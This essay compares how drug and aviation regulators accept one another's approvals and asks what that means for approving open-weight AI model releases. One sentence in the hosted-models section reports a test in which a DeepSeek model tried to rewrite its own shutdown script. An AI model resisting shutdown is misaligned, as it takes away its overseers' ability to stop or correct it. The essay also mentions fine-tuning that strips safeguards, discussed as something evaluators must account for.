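# Mutual recognition of AI release approvals: lessons from drug and aviation regulation

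## What does it mean for one regulator to accept another's approval?

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which governments accept specified findings or decisions of one another's regulators as their own. Drug regulators accept foreign factory inspections and aviation authorities accept foreign certificates, so they don't have to repeat work that a trusted partner has already done. Some people now want the same for artificial intelligence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a mutual recognition mechanism for AI rules, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades countries partly on their role in recognizing certificates across borders. The hardest case would be the release of open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

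### Open-weight and hosted models

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training adjusts these weights, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The trained weights are stored in what amounts to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, points out that anyone who obtains this file is in the same position as if they had trained the model themselves, without having paid for the training.

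An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. Journalists often call such models "open source", but most developers keep back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users can write to it through a chatbot, send it requests from their own software, or sometimes fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples), but the weights stay with the provider.

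A provider that hosts its model has a good deal of control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: watch how people use the model, cap their requests, cut off an account, repair a safeguard, investigate abuse, or withdraw the model altogether. None of these controls apply to a downloaded copy, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to use filters at all. In a recent test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

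Developers have begun to treat releasing a model as a hosted service and releasing its weights as separate decisions. ChinaTechNews reported that, under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval for the hosted service does not cover the weights, which need their own internal approval. The makers of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, first let vetted security partners examine it, then widened access, and published the weights last.

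Open-weight models are also close to the frontier, the highest level of capability available at the time. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

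### What a pre-release evaluation looks for

A pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the developer makes it available. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), its AI Security Institute examines how well models can carry out cyberattacks, how much they can help with biology and chemistry, how autonomously they behave and how strong their safeguards are.

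Good safeguards count much less in favour of an open-weight model than a hosted one, because users can remove them. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. The evaluator therefore has to ask what the worst modified version could do. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that the ordinary method of typing in questions and grading the answers gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Evaluators get a tighter estimate by retraining the model on harmful material or editing its weights, and then measuring what it can do.

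Some government testers already work partly this way. CAISI, the American testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Evaluators also want to know a release's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. DeepSeek's policy is to compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones. This comparison is sensible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a series of releases can each add an acceptably small risk and together add a large one. The report also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. An evaluation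 produces evidence, which is sometimes rather weak, and somebody still has to decide what to do with it.

### Approval before sale

Drugs and aircraft need a regulator's approval before they can be sold. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The maker has to show that the product is safe, so the regulator can refuse approval without showing that it is dangerous.

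American drug approval grew out of a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, mainly for children with strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but no one had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before federal inspectors had collected the remaining stock. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object; amendments in 1962 gave it 180 and also required trials to show that the drug worked. Aircraft makers go through a similar process. They agree on a set of tests with the Federal Aviation Administration, carry them out on prototypes on the ground and in the air, and may produce and sell the design once the agency has verified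 the results.

The AI counterpart would be a release approval, an official decision that a developer may make a model available. This differs from an evaluation, though the two are easily confused. NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as a way to share information and drive voluntary improvements, which is much weaker than a power to refuse release. *Certified Safe* calls for such a power over frontier models, and says one of the main obstacles is the difficulty of devising experiments reliable enough to show that a model meets each safety requirement.

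### Test data, competence and approval

A regulator may accept foreign test data, a foreign inspector's competence, or a foreign regulator's final approval, and these are very different commitments.

Accepting foreign test data is the smallest commitment. The receiving regulator (the authority whose acceptance the maker is seeking) uses measurements from a laboratory abroad instead of repeating the experiment, but still decides for itself what they mean. For an AI model, the data might be its scores on a set of hacking tasks, with a record of how hard the evaluators tried to remove its safeguards. The regulator can fairly ask who did the measuring. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on the checking of AI systems and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 admit an independent third party, with some overlap.

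Accepting a foreign inspector's competence goes further, because the receiving regulator checks the people and procedures that produce results instead of checking each result. Under the European Community and Canada's *Sectoral Annex on Good Manufacturing Practices (GMP)*, each side accepts certificates about drug factories from the other's authorities once those authorities have passed a confidence-building exercise and have equivalent status. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the regulators' forum IMDRF, describes a similar arrangement for medical devices. One audit of a manufacturer by an approved auditing organisation satisfies the relevant requirements of several countries, and the regulators reassess the auditing organisations every year because competence can lapse. The AI scorecard in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also belongs at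 this level, since one of its criteria is whether a country's accreditation body, which vouches for laboratories and certifiers, has signed an international recognition arrangement.

Accepting the final approval is the largest commitment. The receiving regulator lets the product go on sale because the regulator that examined it first has allowed it. Besides findings of fact, an approval includes a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, for whom, and in return for what benefit. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) advises medicines regulators to check whether a foreign conclusion holds at home, where patients may have other illnesses or the climate may spoil the product sooner. For AI, Tse and colleagues hold that the same capability can be tolerable in one society and not in another, depending on how resilient each is, for instance in its cyber defences or its screening of DNA orders.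 Two regulators could therefore agree on every test result and still reasonably disagree about the release.

The law may also let a regulator accept some parts of a foreign approval but not others. IMDRF gives the example of a regulator that could lawfully accept foreign audit results but not foreign decisions on a device's technical file. It recognised the audits immediately, used foreign work to shorten its own review of the technical files, and began changing the law.

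### Harmonisation, reliance and mutual recognition

Harmonisation means that regulators adopt common technical requirements but have no duty to accept one another's decisions. For example, two countries have harmonised if they set the same driving test but make every newcomer take it again. The benefit is that each country can interpret the other's results.

Reliance means using another regulator's work as evidence while still making one's own decision, much as a driving examiner might read a newcomer's foreign test record and ask only for a short drive on local roads. Under WHO's definition, the relying authority gives "significant weight" to the foreign assessment but remains responsible for the outcome. Singapore handles many medical devices this way. A maker with approval from a regulator on Singapore's list submits proof of that approval and a summary of the technical documents. The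 Singaporean authority then conducts a shorter review, may ask for more information, and makes the final decision.

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's approval without making its own decision, as when two countries let holders of each other's driving licences drive. Australia and the United Kingdom have such an agreement for medical devices. Each can accept certain certificates from the other, and Britain can do so without further review. Recognition can also be one-way, when a country accepts foreign decisions and asks for nothing in return.

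Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. WHO and IMDRF both class recognition as a form of reliance, and *Advancing GMP inspection reliance from pilots to practice* (2026), a paper from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, places the two on a single scale from informal pilots to agreements that make reliance a legal obligation. The terms are used even more loosely in AI policy. The "mutual recognition mechanism" in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* consists of periodic reviews and updates of safety standards to keep national rules compatible, which is closer to harmonisation. In any proposal, it matters what the parties would accept and who would make the final decision, because mutual recognition of release approvals would be a much larger undertaking than mutual recognition of test data.

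Reliance and recognition both require the product to be the same one the first regulator examined. WHO calls this "sameness" and asks for a match in composition, strength, manufacturing process and intended use, among other things. An open-weight model can meet this requirement at release, since the published file can be identical to the tested one, but a copy that somebody has fine-tuned would not.

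### What states gain and what they give up

The most obvious benefit is less duplicate work. If five regulators each inspect the same factory, four of the inspections may add little, and those inspectors could have gone to a factory that nobody had inspected. Manufacturers get faster decisions, and patients or passengers get the product sooner. Smaller regulators gain expertise they could not afford to keep in-house, though WHO says well-resourced agencies benefit too.

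These reasons apply fairly well to AI testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI companies would prefer some harmonisation among the national institutes that test their models. It also argues that the institutes could specialise, for example with one studying the inner workings of models and another studying biological risks. Few governments have enough people who can do either kind of work.

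Before countries sign a mutual recognition agreement, they usually have to establish that their regulatory systems are equivalent, which WHO warns takes considerable time and resources. This can involve parallel reviews, exchanges of staff and new legislation. A regulator that relies on others for long enough may lose the ability to tell good foreign work from bad, so WHO tells agencies to keep their own scientific expertise.

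A state that recognizes another's approvals gives up its own review of each product. If the approving regulator wrongly approves a product, the receiving regulator has no review in which to catch the mistake. Governments seldom give up review entirely. Australia accepts the decisions of certain foreign device regulators, but it can audit particular applications, and the devices must still meet Australian safety requirements. A regulator also can't rely on an assessment that its partner never made. In another of IMDRF's examples, a regulator finds that its prospective partner exempts low-risk devices from registration, so it relies on the partner only for moderate and high-risk ones.

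It is unclear whether this kind of acceptance could govern open-weight releases. Governments might readily share test data and trust one another's evaluators in some fields, yet each still want a say over the release itself. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. When Canada accepts a European factory certificate, it is deciding about medicines that enter Canada, and it could turn them away. But when a government approves an open-weight release, the model in effect becomes available in every country at once, including those that would have refused it. A receiving regulator therefore has to be involved before the weights are published, because afterwards it has very little left to accept or reject.

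## How do drug regulators rely on one another's work?

Drug regulators have cooperated for decades under arrangements that differ mainly in what a regulator must accept. Some set common standards but leave each regulator to make its own decisions. The agreement between the European Union and the United States also lets each side rely on the other's factory inspections. Within the EU, national regulators must accept one another's approvals unless they see a serious risk to public health. This is drug regulation's closest parallel to mutual recognition of AI release approvals.

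### Common guidelines and a common application

Drug companies used to face different technical requirements in America, Europe and Japan, and sometimes had to repeat studies to satisfy them all. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from the three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to agree on common requirements. It has been a non-profit organisation under Swiss law since 2015, according to IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*.

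Regulators and companies both send experts to the working groups that draft ICH guidelines, and the regulators then adopt the guidelines and put them into effect at home. Some industry associations are full members of ICH, but IFPMA can only attend meetings of the governing Assembly, without a vote. A national regulator that wants to join must already have implemented at least three guidelines, which cover how to establish a drug's shelf life, manufacture active ingredients and run trials in people, as SBE News (2025) reported when Nigeria became a member.

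ICH also designed a standard layout for applications, the Common Technical Document, which has five modules. The first holds each region's required forms and labelling. The other four are common to all regions and cover, in order, summaries, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. A company can therefore send largely the same file to the FDA and to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU.

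The two agencies remain free to disagree about that file. ICH members agree to follow its guidelines but make no promise about one another's decisions, so ICH is only a case of harmonisation. This may be why it has grown easily. It had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Nigeria and South Africa had become members the previous November, and Pakistan and New Zealand had just become observers. A similar AI agreement might settle how testers report a model's results and the effort they put into removing its safeguards. Governments would give up very little by signing it, and they could make much better use of one another's reports.

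### Shared inspection standards

Laboratory tests on a few tablets are a poor guide to the rest of the batch if the factory is badly run. Regulators therefore send inspectors to check that manufacturers follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules on things like cleanliness, equipment and record-keeping. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of drug inspectorates formed in 1995, maintains a common GMP guide and trains inspectors to apply it consistently.

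Joining PIC/S is slow. An authority can begin with a "pre-accession" stage, which gives it up to two years to find the gaps between its system and the membership requirements. When China applied for this stage, PIC/S (2021) described it as voluntary but highly recommended. Jordan's regulator had already finished it when it submitted a complete membership application in January 2021. PIC/S assessors studied its documents, and an audit team visited in April 2025 and recommended admission. A compliance sub-committee endorsed the recommendation, the full committee voted unanimously in favour that November, and the regulator became the 57th participating authority on 1 January 2026, almost five years after it applied. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have also applied for membership, while Ghana and the United Arab Emirates have started pre-accession. Under the PIC/S reassessment programme, auditors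 periodically check that existing members still meet the requirements.

A PIC/S member still has no legal duty to accept another member's inspection. PIC/S revised its founding document on 2 November 2026 and put more emphasis on inspection reliance, but it continues to describe the scheme as legally non-binding. It contrasts the scheme with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention of 1970, a treaty whose parties did recognise one another's inspections. Even the common guide relies on members adopting it voluntarily. In September 2026, when PIC/S changed the rules on the samples that factories keep from each batch, it "invited" members outside the European Economic Area to copy the change into their own guides.

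Through PIC/S membership, an inspectorate knows which standard a foreign colleague applied and that auditors have examined the colleague's agency. It can then decide for itself whether to send its own team. Some members have gone further. According to *Broader Acceptance of GMP Inspection Reports from PIC/S Countries*, the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, who work together as the Access Consortium, issued a separate statement that they would rely more on one another's inspections and accept the results. This suggests that PIC/S membership alone did not commit them to doing so.

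### The EU-US agreement on factory inspections

The European Community and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, with an annex under which each side was to rely on the other's good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections of drug factories. They never fully implemented the annex, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). After several years of pilot projects, a revised annex took effect on 1 November 2017.

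The revised annex required each side to establish that the other's inspectors were as capable as its own. The EU had only one agency to assess, and in June 2017 it confirmed that the FDA could carry out inspections at an equivalent level. The FDA had much more to do, because national authorities carry out inspections in the EU and it chose to assess each of them. It did not consider it sufficient that they all worked under the same European law, or that most of them belonged to PIC/S, as the FDA did. It recognised a first group, including France, Italy and Spain, on the day the annex took effect, and added the others in batches. Germany was recognised on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July. The assessments of all 28 member states took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

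The FDA then repeated the process for veterinary medicines. It recognised 16 member states in May 2023 and did not finish the rest until 29 May 2026, although it already knew many of these countries' inspectorates from the first round. Governments that hope to recognise one another's AI evaluators should probably expect a similarly slow process, because even after they sign an agreement, somebody has to visit each institute and find out whether its staff can do the work.

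Suppose a factory in New Jersey makes blood-pressure tablets for the German market. FDA inspectors visit the factory and find that it complies with GMP. Under the agreement, the German authorities rely on that finding instead of sending their own team. The factory then makes a batch, tests it, and issues a signed certificate that the batch meets the terms of the drug's marketing authorisation (its licence for sale). When the tablets reach Europe, a Qualified Person, an expert responsible for releasing drugs onto the EU market, verifies that the manufacturer made and tested them in the United States. Importers have not had to retest such batches since 11 July 2019, when the FDA recognised the last member state, but a Qualified Person must still certify and release each batch, according to Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019).

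If the New Jersey factory made human vaccines, the agreement would not yet apply to it, although a joint committee may extend it to vaccines later. It also excludes advanced therapies, such as those based on genes or cells, for now. If the factory were in India, the German authorities would have more discretion. Since 1 October 2025 European regulators have been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, but they decide case by case, according to the risk, and may only postpone their own inspection.

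The parties don't have to trust each other unconditionally. EMA notes that, exceptionally, both sides "reserve the right to inspect in each other's territory at any time." If German officials doubted an FDA report on a plant in New Jersey, they could inspect the plant themselves. This right probably made the agreement easier to sign, since neither side has to rely on an inspection it doubts, but using it often would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

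The agreement covers inspections, not marketing approvals. FDA inspectors in New Jersey can establish that the factory makes the tablets properly, but their inspection does not establish whether the drug lowers blood pressure or whether its side effects are acceptable. The company still needs separate approvals to sell the tablets in the United States and Germany, and either regulator could refuse the drug even if both consider the factory faultless. The agreement shows that two large regulators can accept each other's inspections after about two decades of effort and while keeping a way out, but it does not show that they accept each other's drug approvals.

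### Mutual recognition of approvals inside the EU

Many new drugs reach the EU market through a central route, in which EMA assesses the drug and the European Commission grants one approval for the whole Union. Other drugs, including many generics, have national approvals. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a company that holds an approval in one member state can ask other states to recognise it.

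Suppose Portugal has approved a drug and the company selling it wants to sell it in Austria and Finland too. The company asks Portugal to act as the reference member state and sends the same documents to all three countries. Portugal has 90 days to write or update its assessment report, which it sends to the others with the approved label, leaflet and prescribing information. Austria and Finland have 90 days to approve these documents and another 30 to issue their own national approvals. The whole process should take about seven months.

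A related route, the decentralised procedure, is for drugs that no member state has approved yet. The company chooses a reference state, which drafts a report within 120 days, and the other states where it has applied comment on the draft before any state approves the drug. Because of this early review, the procedure may be the better precedent for open-weight models. However, it leaves out states where the company has not applied, and an open-weight release would affect those too.

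A state may object to an approval only for a "potential serious risk to public health", a phrase that the Commission defines in guidelines. Finland could not refuse the drug on the grounds that it already had enough blood-pressure medicines, or that its reviewers would have preferred a different trial design. To object, it would have to give detailed reasons to the company and the other states. The dispute would then go to a coordination group with one representative from each member state, and the states would have 60 days to agree.

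If they failed, the case would go to EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. The committee hears the company, issues a reasoned opinion within 60 days, and must re-examine the case if the company asks. The Commission then drafts a decision, gives the member states 22 days to comment in writing, and takes a final decision that binds all of them and gives them 30 days to comply. If each stage took its full time, the process would last about 13 months from the original request, or longer with a re-examination.

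The decision binds both the state that approved the drug and the one that objected. If the Commission sided with Finland, Portugal would have to revoke its approval or change its terms. If the Commission sided with Portugal, Finland would have to approve a drug that its own experts considered dangerous. Austria, which had no objection, could have approved the drug during the dispute, but it would also have to follow the final decision. Neither one state's approval nor one state's objection is final, because an objection sends the drug for review by a body that represents the whole Union.

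If urgent action is essential to protect public health, a member state may also suspend sales of a drug on its own territory until the final decision, but it must tell the Commission and the other states why by the end of the next working day. This makes the duty of recognition easier for governments to accept, because they can protect their own patients while the dispute continues. The procedure depends on an authority above the member states that can overrule them. An international scheme for AI would have to create such an authority, and an emergency suspension would do little once people had downloaded a model's weights.

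### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has just rewritten these rules. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), it published a new regulation and directive on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December, and most of their provisions will apply from December 2028. The older procedure continues until then.

The reform mostly makes recognition faster. The Commission's health department, DG SANTE, set out the new timetable in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026). For a drug that no state has approved, the reference state will have 105 days to write its report and the others 75 days to agree. If a state has already approved the drug, the reference state will normally have to send its report within 30 days instead of 90, or up to 90 if another state asks for an update. Companies will have to tell every member state about an application,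 and a state left out of the application may ask to join if its patients need the drug. This is meant to help small markets that companies tend to ignore.

Disputes will also work differently under the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) produced in February. The coordination group can still settle a case by consensus within 60 days. If it can't, it sends the majority's position to the Commission, with an account of everyone who disagreed. The Commission may then ask EMA's committee for an opinion, but it no longer has to. This should save time when a single state objects on weak grounds. But it also removes the guarantee of a scientific review when national experts can't agree, so the effect will depend largely on how readily the Commission asks for one anyway.

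The same text discourages companies from getting a drug approved in one member state and immediately seeking recognition in others. For the first year after an approval, the reference state must refuse a request for mutual recognition unless another member state has expressed interest in the drug. A company that wants to sell in several states soon would do better to apply to all of them at the start. The EU thus seems to prefer that states assess a drug together, even though it has a working procedure for recognising an approval that one state has already given.

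### One-way reliance in the United Kingdom

Britain left the EU's procedures when it left the Union, and it now uses foreign approvals without a treaty. In January 2024 its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the International Recognition Procedure. A company can use it if a trusted regulator has already approved the drug. The trusted regulators are those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. The company sends the MHRA the foreign regulator's assessment with its application. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days in straightforward cases and 110 days in more complicated ones, much faster than a full assessment.

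Despite its name, the MHRA's International Recognition Procedure is a form of reliance, because the MHRA makes its own decision and may refuse a drug that a listed regulator has approved. It is also one-way. The FDA did not have to agree to anything, and has not agreed to do anything for British approvals in return. Britain could therefore set the scheme up without negotiating, and can change the list when it likes. A government with few AI testers of its own could do the same now for hosted models, by publishing a list of foreign institutes whose evaluations it will take into account, but it would have no say in how those institutes work.

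Britain takes part in a more equal exchange through the Access Consortium, which the MHRA is chairing this year (MHRA, 2026). The five regulators can divide up the assessment of a new drug, with one examining the manufacturing data, for instance, and another the clinical trials. Each then makes its own decision based on the combined work. This saves effort while a drug is under review, whereas the International Recognition Procedure helps only after another regulator has finished its review.

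### How often American and European regulators agree

Accepting a foreign approval has little downside if the two regulators would nearly always reach the same decision. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016*, Kashoki and colleagues (2020), who worked at the FDA and EMA, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications, including the type of approval and the uses allowed. The agencies agreed on whether to approve in 91% to 98% of cases.

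This figure is high, but most applications that reach both agencies are fairly good, and two regulators that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. If each independently approved 90% of applications at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. The agencies clearly did better than that, but the overall rate is a poor guide to how they handle doubtful cases, which are the ones a receiving regulator most wants to review itself. A sceptic could also point out that the agencies were assessing their own work.

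The reasons for disagreement are more informative than the rate. Most often the agencies had drawn different conclusions about whether the drug worked. Sometimes this was because the company had given them different clinical data, which can easily happen when it applies to one agency later and has more results by then. Regulators could largely remove that cause by requiring identical files, as the EU already does for mutual recognition. In other cases the agencies disagreed about the strength of the same data, despite a common application format, a good deal of contact between their staff and more than two decades of common guidelines. Neither agency has agreed to be bound by the other's approvals.

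## How do aviation authorities accept one another's certificates?

Under a 1944 treaty, an airliner can fly to almost any country on a safety certificate from the country that registered it. Selling a new type of aircraft abroad is harder, because the importing country normally issues its own certificate for the design. Its regulator does much less work than the regulator that first certified the design, and may do none for small changes to an approved design.

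### The division of duties among states

Governments signed the treaty, usually called the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944, according to the official text in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the United Nations agency that sets standards under the Convention.

Suppose an American company designs an airliner, a leasing firm registers one in Ireland, and a Kenyan airline flies it. The United States is the state of design. Its regulator examines the design shared by every aircraft of this type and issues a type certificate if the design meets the safety requirements. Ireland is the state of registry. It gives this aircraft a certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Kenya is the state of the operator, so it licenses the airline and oversees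 how it trains crews, runs flights and arranges maintenance.

One country often holds all of these roles. When a lease splits them between countries, Article 83 bis of the Convention lets the state of registry transfer some of its duties. Ireland might well do this, since Kenyan inspectors will see the aircraft far more often than Irish ones.

### Article 33 and the minimum standards

Article 33 requires each member state to recognise certificates of airworthiness and crew licences from the state of registry, provided that the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. The training firm Sassofia explains that this saves aircraft and pilots from needing a new certificate in every country they visit. If the Irish-registered airliner lands in Brazil, the Brazilian authorities accept its Irish certificate. Because of the condition, somebody has to check which states meet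 the minimum. ICAO does this through its audits, and the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does it through its safety categories.

ICAO's *Annex 8 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) sets minimum standards for aircraft, including their certification, production, maintenance, structural strength, engines and fire protection. Most of the technical standards give an objective and leave the method to each state. A state must write its own detailed airworthiness code or adopt another state's, and must notify ICAO if its rules differ from the international standards.

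ICAO originally wanted more uniformity. The first version of Annex 8, in 1949, provided for certifying aircraft in common international categories, but states could not agree on performance standards and ICAO abandoned the idea in 1956. It then published detailed examples of how to comply, and treated any national code with an appreciably lower level of safety as a violation. By 1970 most of these examples had not been updated since 1957. In its own review, ICAO attributed the slow progress mainly to the examples' semi-compulsory status, and in 1972 it replaced them with guidance that states could ignore.

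An AI treaty would probably run into the same problem if it prescribed particular tests and passing scores instead of objectives. But even broad standards take time to come into effect. ICAO's Council adopted requirements for remotely piloted aircraft in March 2021, and they became applicable on 26 November 2026.

### Why countries also sign bilateral agreements

Article 33 covers aircraft that visit a country. If a French airline buys an American aircraft and registers it in France, France becomes the state of registry and must issue the certificate of airworthiness itself, so it needs to know that the design meets European requirements. According to the foreword to Annex 8, the rules on type certificates are not among the minimum standards that lead to recognition under Article 33, so France has no duty under that article to accept the American type certificate.

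Without a further agreement, each importing regulator could repeat the entire certification. Bilateral agreements set how much of the original regulator's work the importing one will use. Each pair of authorities needs its own terms. Britain and Brazil amended theirs on 16 June 2026, according to the UK CAA's *Updated TIP amendment signed between the CAA and ANAC* (2026). Separate agreements are cumbersome, since ten authorities would need 45 to cover every pair, but they let each authority choose partners it trusts. The American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities also try to settle common problems in a joint management team, although this did not prevent a dispute between the United States and Canada in 2026.

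The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies designs for the whole EU. Its *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out detailed rules for the agreement between the United States and the EU. It requires each authority to give the other's certifications "the same validity" as those it makes under its own law.

American and European requirements still differ, and neither set is always stricter, so the two authorities apply each other's rules. When the FAA certifies an American aircraft that will also go to Europe, it checks the design against the European requirements too, and EASA accepts its findings for most of the design. AI regulators could do the same. An American institute could, for example, test a model against a British limit on help with biological weapons, even if the American limit were more permissive. Countries that tolerate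 different levels of risk could then share most of the testing, as long as each had written its limits clearly enough for foreign testers to apply.

### Acceptance, streamlined validation and technical validation

The FAA and EASA recognize each other's design approvals by three routes. Under acceptance, one authority's approval is immediately valid for the other, with no application or second certificate. For example, if an American manufacturer alters a cabin bracket without appreciably affecting the aircraft's weight, strength or reliability, EASA treats the change as approved once the FAA approves it. Acceptance also covers most repair designs, as well as equipment built to certain published standards. EASA accepts many American replacement parts this way too, but it applies stricter conditions to critical ones.

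Under streamlined validation, the receiving authority issues its own certificate without a technical review. It checks that the application is complete, then has 15 working days to approve a design change or 20 to approve a new type. Under technical validation, the authority's engineers examine part of the design.

The approving authority decides which route applies. A project that raises certain kinds of doubt is "Non-Basic" and goes to technical validation. Nearly all new type certificates are Non-Basic. The exceptions are those for piston engines and propellers, which are "Basic" unless they need something like an exemption or a special condition (an extra requirement for a feature the ordinary rules don't cover).

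For major changes to an existing design there are ten criteria, and meeting any one of them makes the change Non-Basic. They include:

- technology that is new to the receiving authority
- familiar technology in a novel use
- a new method of showing that the design complies
- a subject on the receiving authority's public list of "safety emphasis items".

An authority can call a technology new only if it is new to the whole organisation, not just to the engineers on a particular project. Managers are responsible for telling their staff about earlier cases.

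The receiving authority must process an application under the approving authority's classification even if it disagrees, but it can mark the project for a later audit. This rule stops a cautious regulator from turning every application into a full review. However, a mistake by the approving authority could let an unusual feature through without a second examination.

The receiving authority gets some protection by auditing a yearly sample of the approvals it accepted without review. The two authorities use the results to revise their criteria and train staff. Neither may use them to question an existing certificate unless they reveal an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules, so the audits mainly check the partner's judgement.

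### From the first certificate to the second

A company in Kansas might design a new business jet and want to sell it in Europe. It applies to the FAA, which determines the requirements the jet must meet, and asks for European validation at the same time, which the procedures call concurrent validation. The FAA classifies the jet as Non-Basic and sends EASA an application package that describes the design, its unusual features, any exemptions, and how the company will show compliance. EASA acknowledges the package within ten working days and has 30 to request anything missing.

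EASA then drafts a work plan listing what it will examine. The company presents the design at familiarisation meetings, which the FAA normally attends. Suppose the jet has ordinary landing gear but a type of de-icing system that EASA has never dealt with. EASA may look closely at the de-icing system and write a special condition for it. It leaves the landing gear to the FAA, which verifies on EASA's behalf that the gear meets European requirements.

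Even for the de-icing system, EASA's engineers must justify each request for a test report, and their managers must approve it. If the work plan goes beyond the Non-Basic criteria, the FAA is supposed to challenge it. European pilots typically fly a new jet towards the end of the project to learn how it handles and to catch late problems, but they are not allowed to use these flights to repeat the FAA's tests. If the authorities disagree about what a rule means, the authority whose rule it is decides. Other disputes go up through the managers to a joint board.

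Once EASA has finished its own review, it tells the FAA that it is ready for a statement of compliance. The FAA completes its certification and confirms in writing that the jet meets the European requirements, and EASA issues the second type certificate. A German buyer can then import one of the jets and register it in Germany, where the national authority issues a certificate of airworthiness for that aircraft. Article 33 requires other countries to recognise the German certificate when the jet flies there.

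The company could also have taken a sequential route, waiting until the FAA had finished or nearly finished. It might then have had to alter the jet or repeat tests, because nobody had considered the European requirements the first time. Several authorities can certify an aircraft at around the same time, even if it has fairly new features. Embraer's Phenom 300EV, a Brazilian jet with a system that can land it in an emergency, had Brazilian, American and European certification by late August 2026, according to AirPro News' *Embraer Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification With Autoland* (2026).

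Later design changes must also go through one of the three routes. On 15 October 2026, for example, EASA approved an upgrade for older HondaJets that adds new avionics and raises the maximum take-off weight by 300 pounds (Comoglio, 2026, *EASA Validates HondaJet APMG-S Upgrade Package for Europe*).

Concurrent validation, like the EU's decentralised procedure for drugs, would suit open-weight models because the second regulator begins work early. A developer could give two institutes the same model, and the second could concentrate on whatever was new. But an open-weight developer would have to hold back the release everywhere until both regulators had finished, whereas the Kansas company can still sell jets in America if EASA needs another six months.

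### What each authority must do after approval

Certification tests do not reveal every fault, and some appear only after years of flying. In 1994 ICAO added responsibilities for the state of design to Annex 8, so that one authority would follow each aircraft type throughout its life. Under the US-EU procedures, that authority collects and investigates reports of malfunctions, defects and accidents. The states that register the aircraft must report potentially unsafe conditions to that authority.

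Suppose German mechanics find cracks in the fuel pump of one of the Kansas jets. The German authority tells the FAA, which can compare the report with others from around the world. If the FAA decides that the fault is dangerous and likely to occur in other jets of the type, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that might require owners to inspect or replace the pump. The FAA sends EASA a copy when it publishes the directive, or warns EASA beforehand in an emergency. It also tells EASA the estimated repair costs, how many aircraft are affected worldwide and whether spare parts are available.

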